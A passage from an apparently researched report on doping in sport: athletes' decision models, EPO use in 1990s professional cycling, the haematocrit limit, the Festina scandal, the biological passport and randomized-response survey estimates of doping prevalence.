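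Even so, the estimate shows how someone who would refuse Goldman's drug could still decide to dope. Suppose an athlete would accept up to a 10 percent chance of death for a certain gold medal. If he has little hope of winning without the drug, he values his life at about ten times the medal. In the earlier contest between two equal athletes, where the prize was worth 100, his death would count as a loss of 1,000. He would never take a drug that was sure to kill him, but a 1 percent chance of death is an expected loss of only 10. A 10 percent chance of detection adds another 20. The total of 30 is below the deterrence threshold of 50, so he dopes. He would stop only if the risk of death rose above 3 percent.

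The known risks of steroids may well be lower than that. The Danish steroid users described earlier had about 1.6 more deaths per thousand people each year than the comparison group. Even if steroids caused all of those extra deaths, the added risk of death would be about 0.8 percent over five years.

Athletes who are asked Goldman's question know exactly what the drug will do to them and when, and almost all of them refuse it, so it is wrong to say that athletes will dope whatever the harm. Nobody can give them that certainty about EPO or steroids. Even a fully informed athlete knows only the odds, and may reasonably think the risk is worth taking. The chance of escaping serious harm probably matters more than a delay before it, which doesn't seem to be enough to persuade people, since Goldman's drug also comes with five good years and hardly anybody wants it.

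Many athletes don't even know the odds. In USADA's 2002 survey, 88 percent thought steroids were dangerous even if used for only a few months, but a significant number didn't know that steroids could cause psychotic symptoms and death. Better information might deter athletes who had underestimated the danger, but it could make doping more attractive to those who had overestimated it.

### What the question leaves out

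Athletes' answers to an imaginary offer may not match what they would do. Woolf, Mazanov and Connor interviewed 30 athletes for *The Goldman Dilemma is dead* and found that the certainty of death made the question implausible to them. According to Adelphi University, the athletes wanted to marry and have children, and they didn't believe a pill could replace years of training or escape detection. Some people who say no may therefore be rejecting the scenario without weighing the medal against their lives. A yes is just as hard to interpret, because athletes risk nothing by accepting a magic drug that nobody can supply. In its essay, the Sports Integrity Initiative doubts that Goldman's athletes would have given the same answer if he had been holding the pill and they had to swallow it on the spot.

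Athletes also have reasons to hide their interest in drugs. The Salt Lake Tribune (2018) reported on another USADA survey, of 886 athletes, in which 65 percent agreed that the US Olympic Committee and sports federations put pressure on elite athletes to win medals, but only a small number said they would be tempted to dope. Athletes may well be careful about what they tell the agency that tests them, and Hu and colleagues cite estimates of actual doping at one athletics world championships that are well above 12 percent. Connor and colleagues say more research is needed to establish whether answers to the Goldman question predict doping.

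Surveys that describe more ordinary situations may be more useful. In *To dope or not to dope*, 645 elite athletes in 40 sports imagined deciding whether to dope. Side effects and legal and social sanctions were among the strongest deterrents, while a threat to their careers was one of the main things that might tempt them. Leeds Beckett University's *Research reveals athletes' willingness to dope* describes a survey of over 700 athletes in which those at national level were the most willing to dope. That fits Leadbetter's argument that athletes just short of the top may have the most to gain from doping.

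Goldman's question leaves out the athlete's rivals, which is its most serious omission as a test of the race to the bottom. The drug guarantees victory, so it makes no difference whether anyone else is doping. The young professional cyclist in Marty and colleagues' report had to decide whether to take a dangerous drug to keep up with other riders, rather than a deadly one to get ahead of them. It would be better to ask athletes whether they would take a drug with a known risk if most of their rivals were using it and they would probably lose their contracts without it.

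In USADA's 2002 survey, 91 percent of athletes said they would not dope even if a major competitor did. That leaves at most 9 percent who might dope because of a rival, compared with up to 19 percent who might do it for a gold medal. This is some evidence against the idea that athletes dope because their rivals do. But a single doped competitor puts much less pressure on an athlete than a doped field, and the athletes weren't told that staying clean would end their careers.

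## Professional cycling and EPO, 1990 to 2001

Professional cyclists in the 1990s faced a different choice from the one in Goldman's question. EPO might help them win and might kill them, but neither was certain, and most of their rivals seemed to be taking it. They also had little fear of getting caught, because no laboratory could detect the drug until 2000.

The best evidence on how riders decided whether to dope comes from the commission's report by Marty and colleagues and from sworn statements that riders gave USADA for its case against Lance Armstrong, the American who finished first in seven Tours de France in a row from 1999. In 2012, after Armstrong chose not to contest the charges at a hearing, USADA banned him for life and disqualified his results since August 1998. USADA's *Reasoned Decision of the United States Anti-Doping Agency on Disqualification and Ineligibility* describes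 a "massive team doping scheme", and USADA counts 26 sworn witnesses, 15 of them riders. Riders who cooperated risked losing the benefits of cooperation if they lied. But they were also explaining their own conduct many years later, so they had a reason to describe doping as something they had to do.

### A ban without a test

EPO came into medical use in the 1980s as a treatment for anaemia in people with chronic kidney disease, according to *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports*. The International Olympic Committee banned it in 1990, and cycling's world federation, the Union Cycliste Internationale (UCI), did the same in 1991, but neither could enforce the ban because there was no test for EPO.

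The Olympic committee helped pay the Italian doctor Francesco Conconi to develop a test for EPO, and according to Marty and colleagues he was supplying the drug to athletes, including several cycling stars, at the same time. Prosecutors charged him with sporting fraud, but the case ran past its legal time limit and a court dismissed it in 2003. The committee had a test for the Sydney Games in 2000, and the UCI began using a version of it in April 2001, before WADA had validated the method. Even then, laboratories checked for EPO only if someone ordered and paid for the extra analysis, and at some smaller races nobody did.

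In Haugen's model, the size of the penalty hardly mattered throughout the 1990s because the chance of detection was close to zero. Doping was a bad choice only if the damage to a rider's health outweighed half the value of the prize.

Former riders date the arrival of EPO to the late 1980s or early 1990s, when the peloton, the main pack of riders in a race, started "flying". Besides the estimated gain of 10 to 15 percent, Marty and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which raising haematocrit from normal to about 50 percent increased maximum oxygen uptake by 8 to 12 percent. Scientists still disagree about how much this helps in a race. *Erythropoietin doping in cycling* (Heuberger, Cohen Tervaert and colleagues, 2013) found a lack of evidence that EPO worked and concluded that the risks outweighed the benefits. That review did not exist in 1995, but a rider then could see that people he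 used to beat were now faster than him.

According to a 1994 report on Italian professional cycling, 60 to 80 percent of riders were using EPO. Some riders told Marty and colleagues that the figure for the whole peloton was over 90 percent. Neither figure comes from testing, and people who doped may prefer to remember that everyone did. The figures may also describe different years, and some teams seem to have started using EPO only in the middle of the decade. A German inquiry found that the team Telekom began systematic EPO use at a training camp in January 1995. *Affidavit of Stephen Swart* (Swart, 2012) describes a training ride that year on which Armstrong told his teammates on the American team Motorola that those going to the Tour needed to start an EPO programme.

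### What riders knew about the danger

Riders had good reason to think EPO was dangerous. Some feared clots so much that they got up at night to pedal, and many had raised their haematocrit far beyond the level in the laboratory study. Swart recalls that most of his team were above 50 percent during the 1995 Tour. According to Marty and colleagues, some riders reached 58 or 60 percent, and the German inquiry put the level of Bjarne Riis, who won the Tour in 1996, as high as 64. An anti-doping expert told the commission that over 90 percent of riders had a natural level of around 42 or 43. *Drugs of abuse and the adolescent athlete*, a medical review, explains that the way blood flows changes exponentially above 55 percent and faster still above 60.

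Vaughters, Armstrong's teammate on the US Postal Service team, recalls in *Affidavit of Jonathan Vaughters* that the riders' wives and girlfriends also worried about the health risks. More than one wife said she hated the doping and wished the men didn't have to do it.

Rumours also linked EPO to cyclists' deaths. The Dutch cyclist Johannes Draaijer died in early 1990, the year after he finished 20th in the Tour. The Los Angeles Times (1990) called him the 15th competitive cyclist from the Netherlands to die in three years. It reported rumours about EPO but said research did not indicate a link. Draaijer's widow said he had used the drug, but *Draaijer death*, an entry in Dopeology's online database of doping cases, describes the autopsy as inconclusive. Other accounts, which Marty and colleagues repeat as speculation or estimates, blame EPO for the deaths of 18 or about 20 European cyclists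 in the late 1980s.

In 2011, the researcher Bernat López reviewed the scientific literature on EPO's effects in healthy adults and looked into these stories. In passages that members of a cycling forum quote in *Did EPO use really kill some riders?*, he concludes that the story of 18 dead Dutch and Belgian riders "has no empirical basis". Among the names, he found only two riders who might plausibly have taken EPO, a little-known 23-year-old professional and a cyclo-cross rider, and he thought neither was likely to have used such an advanced drug. He also found very little evidence that EPO causes sudden death. He admits that his check of the names isn't conclusive.

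At least one earlier story of this kind rested on weak evidence. Dimeo (2015) describes how a doctor named Prokop blamed drugs for Knud Jensen's death in 1960, then admitted in 2001 that he had never seen the autopsy and had relied only on hearsay. By contrast, *Drugs of abuse and the adolescent athlete* treats a direct link between thickened blood and cyclists' deaths as established.

López makes a good case against the claim that EPO killed 18 riders, because nobody seems to have shown that they took it. That doesn't mean the drug was safe in the way riders later used it. The deaths date from 1987 to 1990, when EPO was only just appearing, and the reports of haematocrits around 60 percent come from the mid-1990s.

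Riders had to decide whether to take EPO without knowing how dangerous it was. In *Affidavit of George Hincapie*, Hincapie remembers people quoting the Italian doctor Michele Ferrari, who worked with cyclists, as saying that EPO was no more dangerous than orange juice. A rider could have heard both that EPO was harmless and that it had killed 20 people. If López is right, accurate information about the deaths might have made EPO more attractive.

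### Why they took it

Hincapie, who turned professional with Motorola at the end of 1993, found in 1995 that it had become very hard to keep up with the peloton, and he learned that the reason was EPO. He thought the team had to choose between using the drug and getting poor results. In 1996, he bought some at a Swiss pharmacy because he had decided that he had to take it to be a professional cyclist. When customs officers found EPO on him as he entered the United States that year, he told them it was medicine, and they let him keep it.

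Lance Armstrong's teammate Frankie Andreu, in *Affidavit of Frankie Andreu*, describes a consensus on the team that they would need EPO because so many of their competitors were using it. In 1999, his wife found some in their refrigerator and was very upset. He told her, "This is the only way I can keep up in the Tour." By then Andreu was riding to help Armstrong win the race, not to win it himself.

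Both men said they doped because their rivals did and they expected to do badly if they stayed clean, which is the reason the prisoner's dilemma predicts. Their statements cannot show whether they would have stayed clean in a clean sport, because they never raced in one. An athlete who would have doped anyway could truthfully say the same things.

A conversation from 1998 is better evidence on this point. Vaughters shared a room with Christian Vande Velde, a new professional, and talked openly with him about using EPO. Vande Velde seemed to accept that he would probably have to dope one day, but he hoped a test for EPO would come first. That hope suggests he was not looking to gain an advantage from the drug. He was in the same position as the hockey players who said they would wear helmets if the league made everyone wear them.

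*Affidavit of Christian Vande Velde* describes how the cyclist came to use EPO through a series of small steps. In 1998, when he was 22, a team doctor calmed him down and gave him injections of what the doctor said were vitamins. The next year, another doctor gave him a product to improve his circulation and assured him that it was legal. At the 1999 Tour, the same doctor offered him testosterone while he was on the massage table, left, and came back a few minutes later for an answer. Vande Velde said yes, knowingly breaking the rules for the first time. He took growth hormone and cortisone in 2000, and then EPO.

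The models earlier in this report treat doping as a single decision between two options, but Vande Velde was already doping when he first took EPO, so he had less to give up than a clean rider. He had hoped for an EPO test, but one was introduced only around the time he began using the drug, too late to keep him clean. He continued to obtain EPO until 2003 despite the test.

Hamilton tells a similar story in *Affidavit of Tyler Hamilton*. He raced without drugs for his first two seasons and the start of his third. Riders called this "paniagua", from the Spanish for bread and water, and their need for a special word suggests how unusual it was. In 1997, the team doctor offered him a testosterone capsule, saying that it was for his health and was not doping. Hamilton knew that it broke the rules but took it. A few months later he had his first injection of EPO and then noticed a significant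 improvement in his endurance and results.

Once nearly everyone was using EPO, riders also stopped feeling that it was wrong. Marty and colleagues found that riders did not consider it cheating, because it gave them no unfair advantage. They cite a remark attributed to the German champion Jan Ullrich that he had never defrauded anyone in his career. In Eber's version of the doping game, athletes feel guilty only about doping against a clean rival. If riders felt the same way, guilt would have discouraged doping in a clean peloton, but it would not have helped make the peloton clean again once doping was widespread.

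### The riders who refused

A few riders turned EPO down and left the sport. Marty and colleagues found that these riders seem to have had alternatives, such as a university degree or another career. Many of the young amateurs who turned professional came from poorer backgrounds, and cycling offered them money and recognition they were unlikely to find elsewhere.

In the earlier example of two equal athletes competing for a prize of 100, an athlete with a doped rival expects to gain nothing if he stays clean. If he dopes, with no chance of detection and harm to his health valued at 15, he expects to gain 35. He will leave the sport only if another career is worth more than 35 to him. With a 10 percent chance of detection, doping would be worth only 15, and he would leave for a less attractive job. The lack of a test therefore encouraged riders to dope and meant that those who refused gave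 up more.

Two riders with the same knowledge and principles could make different choices because one had a degree. Those who left did not necessarily understand the danger better or have stronger consciences. Education did not always keep riders from doping, since Hamilton doped after studying economics at the University of Colorado. The pattern is based on a small number of people, and the commission describes it cautiously.

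Staying in the sport and speaking out was harder. The French rider Christophe Bassons campaigned against doping and wrote about it in a newspaper during the 1999 Tour. Hamilton says that Armstrong rode up to Bassons during a stage, told him he was hurting the sport and suggested he leave cycling. Bassons had left the race a day later. According to Marty and colleagues, speaking out effectively ended his career.

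Other riders doped for years and then gave up. Vaughters moved to a French team, Crédit Agricole, for the 2000 season and was surprised by how little doping there seemed to be, which suggests the estimate of over 90 percent did not apply to every team by then. He says the stress of doping made him want to retire earlier than he otherwise might have, and that another former teammate, Kevin Livingston, told him the same.

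### The 50 percent rule

By 1996, riders were warning the UCI's leaders that EPO use was out of control and that somebody could die during one of the three-week tours. Team doctors and managers "begged them to start blood controls", as Marty and colleagues put it. The UCI could not test for EPO, but it could measure haematocrit. From 1997, it barred men with a reading above 50 percent and women above 47 percent from racing for 15 days. This was a health rule, so a rider who exceeded the limit had not committed a doping offence.

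The commission heard that the UCI had wanted a hematocrit limit of 53 percent and that the riders asked for 50. Even riders who were doping had reason to want a stricter limit, because competition pushed them to take more EPO as well as to start taking it.

Suppose that a moderate dose has a health cost of 15 and a heavy dose has a health cost of 40. A rider on a heavy dose always beats one on a moderate dose, who always beats a clean one. The prize is again 100, equal riders each win half the time, and nobody can detect the drug. Each rider can then expect the following:

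| | Rival stays clean | Rival takes a moderate dose | Rival takes a heavy dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rider stays clean** | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| **Rider takes a moderate dose** | 85 | 35 | −15 |
| **Rider takes a heavy dose** | 60 | 60 | 10 |

If both riders take a moderate dose, either can gain by taking more, so both end up on a heavy dose and each expects a payoff of only 10. If blood tests make heavy doses impossible, both take a moderate dose and each expects 35. Both would prefer a clean race, which is worth 50 to each, but no test at the time could ensure one, so a limit on haematocrit was the best enforceable rule.

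The same reasoning explains why riders might prefer a hematocrit limit of 50 percent to one of 53. If everybody obeys the lower limit, they can all take less EPO without falling behind. Marty and colleagues mention the bargaining only briefly, so some riders may have had other motives, such as holding back rivals who were willing to take bigger risks.

A haematocrit limit of 45 percent would have reduced EPO use further, but it would also have barred some healthy riders who had never doped. The UCI took natural variation into account when it chose 50 percent. Vaughters had an exemption allowing him up to 52 percent because his childhood medical records showed a naturally high level.

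### Permission to dope

The rule dealt with the most dangerous doses, but riders soon read it as permission to use EPO up to the limit. One former rider told Marty and colleagues that anyone who hadn't used EPO before 1997 certainly started after the rule came in. The commission concluded that the rule had helped spread the drug, because the message was basically that "you could dope, but not too much". The commission gave no figures for this increase, and EPO was already spreading for other reasons, but there is good evidence that some riders treated the limit as a target. Vaughters recalls that by the 1999 Tour his teammates' levels were "nailed to the ceiling". He puts one at about 49.9, another at 49, and Armstrong at almost 49, up from 42 or 43 earlier in the year.

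The rule made EPO safer without removing the reason to take it. A clean rider with a haematocrit of 43 was better off against rivals at 50 than against rivals at 60, but by the laboratory estimate, the rivals at 50 still had an 8 to 12 percent advantage in oxygen uptake. He had also lost one of his best reasons for refusing the drug, that keeping up might require a dose that could kill him.

The 50 percent haematocrit limit also favoured riders whose natural level was low. Hamilton's haematocrit was 43 when his team's new doctor measured it in 1997. A rider at that level could add 7 points before reaching the limit, an increase of about 16 percent, while a rider with a natural level of 47 could add only 3 points, or about 6 percent. In a clean race, the rider at 47 would have had the higher haematocrit, but he lost that advantage once both were at 50.

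Hincapie, Vaughters and Vande Velde all say their naturally high haematocrit limited how much EPO they could use. For this reason, the doctor left EPO out of Vande Velde's first doping programme and used growth hormone and cortisone instead. Because the limit applied to the effect of only one drug, it gave such riders a reason to use others. Comparing each rider with his own normal level would have been fairer than setting one limit for everyone, and cycling adopted this approach in 2008 with the biological passport.

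Marty and colleagues think the hematocrit limit probably prevented deaths, though nobody can say how many if López is right that the earlier death toll is a myth. The limit was sensible on health grounds alone, because riders had been racing with hematocrits of 58 or 60 percent and it kept them out of the range where blood thickens fastest.

Fear of EPO persuaded few riders to stop taking it on their own, because a rider who stopped would fall behind. But the same fear helped persuade riders, doctors and managers to ask for a limit that would bind everyone. They knew much the same about the drug in both cases. The difference was that a common limit allowed a rider to protect himself without losing to somebody who didn't.

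### The Festina affair

The UCI wanted to protect the sport's image and was reluctant to do much more than protect riders' health. Police and customs officers eventually exposed what testing had missed. In 1998, officers at the French-Belgian border searched a car belonging to Festina, a team in that year's Tour, and found 234 doses of EPO, 80 of growth hormone and 160 of testosterone. French police arrested the driver, team assistant Willy Voet, and then the team's manager and its doctor. The Tour expelled Festina, apparently the first whole team it had thrown out since the Second World War.

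Police then raided other teams. The Dutch team TVM also had to leave the race, and several more teams withdrew. A French court later found that Festina had a system of doping, and gave Voet and the manager fines and suspended prison sentences. Marty and colleagues point out that people within cycling already knew about doping on this scale. According to Play the Game's *When the silence of sport was broken*, the scandal revealed to the wider public that athletes were taking drugs "on an industrial scale".

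Unlike sports officials, police could search cars and hotel rooms and arrest drug suppliers, so they didn't need a laboratory test to prove that a team had EPO. Italy went further in 2000 by making doping a crime and allowing police to search athletes' homes and tap their telephones. In June 2001, about 200 Italian officers raided the hotels of all 20 teams in the Giro d'Italia, the country's three-week race, and found a range of banned drugs.

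The threat of prison changed how some riders behaved. Vaughters says that in 1999 he avoided bringing EPO into France because he feared police raids. Before the Tour, he asked his team director whether the team planned to bring drugs in, because he didn't want to go to jail. But fear of the police did not stop the doping. Hincapie watched team staff flush drugs down a toilet during the 1998 Tour and still used EPO in that race. The organisers called the 1999 race the "Tour of Renewal", but according to Hamilton, he, Armstrong and Livingston took EPO every third or fourth day for the first two weeks.

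Festina had a more lasting effect on the rules. Until then, each sport could decide for itself which drugs to ban. In 1988, the Spanish rider Pedro Delgado tested positive during the Tour for a drug on the Olympic committee's banned list, but he kept his win because the UCI had not yet banned it. Delgado denies that he took it for illicit reasons. Sports bodies and police also had no common organisation to work through.

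After the scandal, the International Olympic Committee held a world conference on doping in Lausanne in February 1999. The conference led to the founding of WADA on 10 November that year, as an independent agency that would set common standards and coordinate the work of sports organisations and governments. The first World Anti-Doping Code followed in 2003, and in 2005 a UNESCO convention committed governments to supporting it.

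## The biological passport and the Daegu survey: how much doping remains under testing

In 2008, the UCI began keeping a record of each rider's blood values, called the biological passport, to spot changes that suggested doping. Extreme blood values soon became much rarer, and riders say that doping became harder and helped them less.

It is still unclear how many athletes dope despite modern testing. At the 2011 World Championships in Athletics in Daegu, South Korea, 0.5 percent of the athletes tested failed. One anonymous survey there suggested that 44 percent of athletes had doped in the past year, and another suggested 21 percent.

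### How the passport works

An ordinary drug test can find EPO only while traces of it remain in the body. The passport relies on the drug's effects on the blood, which can last for weeks. Zorzoli (2011), in *Biological passport parameters*, describes the system he helped to run as a UCI doctor. Its main measures are haemoglobin, the protein in red blood cells that carries oxygen, and reticulocytes, which are young red cells. The percentage of red cells that are reticulocytes shows how fast the body is making new red cells. EPO speeds up production, so this percentage rises. Once a rider stops taking it, he has more red cells than his body needs, so production slows and the percentage falls below its usual level while his haemoglobin is still high.

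The OFF-score combines haemoglobin and reticulocytes, which are young red blood cells, by taking haemoglobin in grams per litre and subtracting 60 times the square root of the reticulocyte percentage. A rider with a normal haemoglobin level of 150 and 1 percent reticulocytes has a score of 90. If his haemoglobin rises to 165 and his reticulocytes fall to 0.36 percent, his score rises to 129. Either change alone might not be suspicious, but high haemoglobin with few reticulocytes is hard to explain naturally.

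Software compares each result with the range predicted for that athlete. The range is based at first on average values for the population, and it narrows as the athlete's own results are added. By early 2011, more than 60 percent of the riders in the UCI's programme had given over 15 blood samples.

The passport software flags a result if a healthy, clean athlete would have no more than a 1 in 100 chance of producing it, according to *The Influence of Training Load on Hematological Athlete Biological Passport Variables*. Testers across all sports now collect more than 30,000 passport samples a year. Even if every sample came from a clean athlete, the software would flag about 300 of them by chance.

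Before a flagged passport result can lead to a ban, three experts review the athlete's profile without knowing whose it is. They consider how likely the values would be if the athlete were healthy and clean, if he were ill, and if he were doping. An unusual result is weak evidence of doping if an illness would explain it just as well. The athlete can then offer an explanation, and riders have blamed altitude, dehydration and bleeding after a tooth extraction. The UCI opened a case only if all three experts agreed they knew of no reasonable explanation except doping.

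These safeguards protect clean athletes but also let some dopers go unpunished. The experts found that only a few dozen of more than 1,000 profiles suggested blood doping, and the UCI had opened nine cases by the end of 2010. Four riders accepted their punishment, and the Court of Arbitration for Sport ruled against the rider in each of four other cases.

The passport has caught more riders indirectly, by showing officials whom to test. In its first three years, 26 riders tested positive for EPO or similar drugs. Marty and colleagues report that in 20 of these cases, an abnormal blood profile had prompted the test.

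### What changed in cycling

The best published evidence of a change is the share of samples with extreme reticulocyte levels. From 2001 to 2007, about 10 percent of the UCI's samples had reticulocyte levels below 0.4 percent or above 2 percent. That share dropped to 2 or 3 percent after the passport came in, and the most extreme values disappeared from 2009. Zorzoli points out that by then the UCI was also collecting samples away from races, where he would expect to find more doping.

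The UCI had an interest in presenting these figures favourably. Cyclingnews' *UCI reveal biological passport data in defence of cycling* describes how Zorzoli and a colleague announced similar figures in 2010 to answer an Italian prosecutor who had said doping was rife. The figures also can't show how many riders stopped doping, because riders could leave the extreme range either by giving up EPO or by cutting their dose.

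Many riders told Marty and colleagues that the passport had made doping much harder. Those who still doped had to use less, and the commission heard that this had cut the performance gain from 10–15 percent to perhaps 3–5 percent. Clean riders could again compete and sometimes win, particularly in shorter stages.

But the same witnesses disagreed widely about how many riders still doped. One respected figure in the sport estimated 90 percent, and another about 20 percent. A common answer was that three or four teams were clean, three or four were doping, and nobody knew about the rest. Some of the disagreement may come from different definitions of doping.

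Even if nobody gets caught, a smaller gain from doping lowers the chance of detection needed to deter it. In the earlier example of two equal athletes competing for a prize of 100, doping raised an athlete's chance of beating a clean rival from 50 to 100 percent. If it raises that chance only to 75 percent, doping is worth 25 to him instead of 50, whether or not his rival dopes. With a health cost of 15 and a penalty of 200, the chance of detection then has to exceed only 5 percent to keep both athletes clean, instead of 17.5 percent. Smaller doses may also be safer, which would raise the required chance of detection. If the health cost falls to 5, it is 10 percent.

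Marty and colleagues think the smaller gain was a key development because riders would start to believe they could have a career without doping. Vande Velde and Hamilton had both started out clean and then concluded that they couldn't.

The passport also made doping slightly more visible to employers. Teams increasingly asked riders for their blood profiles before signing them, and Zorzoli knew of teams and national federations that had turned riders down because their profiles were abnormal. A rider could therefore lose a job over an abnormal profile even if the evidence was too weak for a ban. Clean riders now had better evidence to offer than a list of negative tests, although a normal profile doesn't prove that a rider is clean.

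### Whether the passport caused the change

The timing suggests that the passport caused the fall in extreme samples. Their share had stayed at around 10 percent for seven years, despite the EPO test and police raids, and fell only when the passport was introduced.

However, cycling changed in other ways around the time the passport was introduced. The UCI said in a statement, reproduced in Canadian Cyclist's *UCI Introduces Biological Passports Program*, that the programme also required a reliable system for tracking riders' whereabouts, so that testers could find them outside competition. In 2008 and 2009, the UCI carried out more than 19,000 tests, about 80 percent of them out of competition. Marty and colleagues list other changes from the same years, including better-targeted tests, more money and a separate anti-doping foundation. A test for a new form of EPO caught several riders at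 the 2008 Tour. Sponsors and German television had also begun to leave the sport, which gave teams a financial reason to change. *Comparison of the Hematological Profile of Elite Road Cyclists* attributes the decline in doping to stricter enforcement generally, including legal action.

Together, these reforms probably did reduce doping in cycling, but nobody can say how much of the reduction was due to the passport. The strongest argument for the passport is that it limits the size of doses by restricting how far a doper can change his blood. More frequent tests make him more likely to be caught but don't set such a limit. The reported fall in gains fits this explanation.

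Athletics offers a useful comparison because its world federation adopted the passport in 2011. Faiss, Saugy and colleagues (2020), in *Prevalence Estimate of Blood Doping in Elite Track and Field Athletes*, analysed 3,683 blood samples from all athletes at the 2011 World Championships in Daegu and the 2013 championships in Moscow. They expected to find less doping in 2013.

The researchers combined seven blood measurements into one score for each athlete. They then worked out how the scores would be distributed if nobody doped, and how they would be distributed if everybody took low doses of EPO, and measured where the real distribution fell between the two. If it was 18 percent of the way from the clean distribution to the doped one, they estimated that 18 percent of the athletes were blood doping.

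The estimate for endurance athletes was 18 percent in 2011 and 15 percent in 2013, a difference that could be due to chance. It fell from 22 to 12 percent among women and rose from 15 to 17 percent among men, but neither change was statistically significant.

This result is disappointing for the passport, but not decisive. Two years is a short time, and athletics had been testing blood since 2001, so Daegu does not fully show what doping was like before blood testing. The federation also announced the Daegu blood tests in advance, which may have deterred some athletes from doping. The method has weaknesses too. Altitude training also changes the blood, but Faiss and colleagues did not know which athletes at Daegu had done it, so they had to assume a proportion.

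The averages hide large differences between countries. One country's estimate dropped from 74 to 9 percent, and another's rose from zero to 27 percent. Most countries had only 10 to 40 endurance athletes, so many of these figures are very uncertain. An earlier, 2011 analysis by Sottas and colleagues found similar extremes. According to Hu and colleagues, its estimates for the men of one country ranged from 54 to 99 percent. A clean athlete may therefore face very different pressure to dope depending on where he trains, even if the same rules apply to everyone in his sport.

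### The Daegu survey

Blood values can't reveal every kind of doping, and athletes may lie if asked directly. For *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (2018), Ulrich, Pope and colleagues surveyed 2,167 athletes at the Daegu championships and at the Pan-Arab Games in Doha a few months later. To encourage honest answers, they made it impossible for anyone to tell what an individual athlete had admitted. More than 93 percent of the athletes they approached agreed to take part.

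Athletes answered "yes" or "no" to one of two questions on a tablet computer, after thinking of somebody whose birthday they knew. If the birthday fell between the 1st and the 10th of the month, they answered a harmless question about whether that person was born between January and June. If it fell later in the month, they answered whether they had knowingly broken anti-doping rules by using a prohibited substance or method in the past 12 months. Nobody else knew which question an athlete was answering, so a "yes" didn't incriminate them.

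The method is known as the unrelated question model. It can't identify a doper, but it can estimate how many there are. About 67.1 percent of birthdays fall after the 10th of the month, so that is the chance, p, that an athlete gets the doping question. The other 32.9 percent get the harmless question, and about half of them should say yes. If d is the share of athletes who doped, and everyone answers honestly, then:

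share answering yes = p × d + (1 − p) × 0.5

Rearranging this gives the share who doped:

d = (share answering yes − (1 − p) × 0.5) / p

The published estimate for Daegu implies that about 45.7 percent of athletes answered yes. An expected 32.9 percent of athletes got the harmless question, and half of them would answer yes, which accounts for 16.45 percentage points. Dividing the remaining 29.25 points by 0.671, the expected share of athletes who got the doping question, gives an estimated doping rate of 43.6 percent. In Doha, about 54.8 percent answered yes, and the same calculation gives 57.1 percent.

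The answers to the harmless question protect athletes' privacy but add noise. The margin of error at Daegu was about plus or minus 4 percentage points, roughly one and a half times what it would have been if every athlete had answered the doping question honestly. That is a small drawback if most dopers would otherwise lie.

Careless answers are a bigger worry. An athlete who presses a button at random has a 50 percent chance of saying yes, so random answers push the estimate towards 50 percent, and both results are suspiciously close to that. But if the true rate at Daegu had been 20 percent, nearly four fifths of the athletes would have had to answer at random to produce the estimate of 43.6 percent, which is hard to believe.

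Athletes who press "yes" automatically could distort the estimates more. They had to press it twice just to reach the survey, and some may have kept pressing it. If about 23 percent of athletes answered this way, a true rate of 20 percent would look like 43.6 percent. Ulrich and colleagues found that the fastest respondents said yes more often. When they removed the fastest 30 percent, the estimates fell to about 30 percent at Daegu and 45 percent in Doha. They treat these as lower bounds, because athletes who were still afraid to admit doping would have made the estimates too low.

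As a check, the researchers also used the same method in Doha to ask about vitamins and other legal supplements. They estimated that 70 percent of athletes had used them, very close to the average of other studies. This is good evidence that the athletes understood the method, although people have less reason to lie about vitamins than about doping.

Drug tests at the two events found far less doping than the survey did. At Daegu, 2 of the 440 athletes tested were positive (0.5 percent), and in Doha, 24 of 670 were (3.6 percent). The survey estimates should be higher, because the survey covered a whole year and every prohibited drug, while a test covers only what is still detectable that day. But at Daegu the survey estimate was about 90 times the positive test rate, or 60 times using the estimate's lower bound.

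### A second survey at the same events

Researchers also tried a newer method at both events. *Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) estimated from the results that 21.2 percent of the athletes at Daegu and 10.6 percent of those in Doha had doped in the past year. Petróczi had also worked on the first survey, with a different group. The new estimates come from a separate set of answers, although some writers have described the paper as a re-analysis of the first survey.

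In this version, athletes read five statements and reported only how many were true. Four were about birthdays, each with a 50 percent chance of being true, and the fifth was that the athlete had doped. The survey offered "0 or 5" as a single answer to protect anyone for whom all five were true.

A clean athlete should report two true statements on average, and a doper three. The average for the whole field should therefore be 2 plus the share who doped, or 2.2 if 20 percent had doped. The average at Daegu was about 1.8, counting answers of "0 or 5" as zero, so the simplest calculation would imply that minus 20 percent of athletes had doped.

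Many athletes had evidently given an answer that was too low, and the result depends on the reason. Petróczi and colleagues assumed that some ignored the instructions and chose one of the three lowest answers at random. In the best-fitting model, this group made up 32 percent of the athletes at Daegu. About 13 percent chose "0 or 5", twice as many as expected, which gives this some support.

Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*, offered another explanation. Athletes had to keep count in their heads, so some may have lost track, and others may have kept their total low on purpose. If athletes counted only about three quarters of the true statements, the same answers imply that at least 36.7 percent had doped at Daegu and 39.9 percent in Doha. To show how much the assumption about counting matters, they created a hypothetical group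 in which 55 percent of athletes doped and some miscounted. The 2022 model fitted this group's answers well but estimated that only 11 percent had doped.

The supplement question helps to decide between the two models, at least for Doha. The 2022 model implies that only 8.6 percent of athletes there had used vitamins or other legal supplements, which is not believable. The rival model gives 55 percent and also fits the Doha answers better. The 10.6 percent estimate for doping in Doha is therefore probably much too low.

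The Daegu survey is harder to judge. It had no question about supplements, and the 2022 model fits its answers better than the rival model does. Blood tests provide a rough check. They suggested that 18 percent of endurance athletes at Daegu were blood doping, so the share of them who had used any prohibited drug over the whole year should be at least that high. But the blood estimate does not cover sprinters and throwers, and it is compatible with a total of 21, 30 or 44 percent.

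Petróczi and colleagues describe another case where the choice of method changed the answer. A study by James and others used both methods on the same people. The unrelated question gave a doping rate of 55.4 percent, and the counting method gave 12.8 percent.

### Other estimates

A survey of American athletes produced much lower figures. Davoren, Rulison and colleagues (2024), in *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing*, emailed every adult athlete covered by USADA's Olympic and Paralympic testing rules in 2020 and analysed replies from 1,398, just over half of those invited. They asked directly about each type of prohibited drug. Between 6.5 and 9.2 percent of athletes reported using at least one in the past year without a medical exemption, depending on how the researchers treated inconsistent answers.

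Cannabis was the most common substance, and 4.2 percent had used it in competition. Only 1.1 percent reported steroids or similar drugs, and 0.4 percent reported peptide hormones, the group that includes EPO. In total, 2.9 percent reported drugs from the categories that athletes use mainly to dope.

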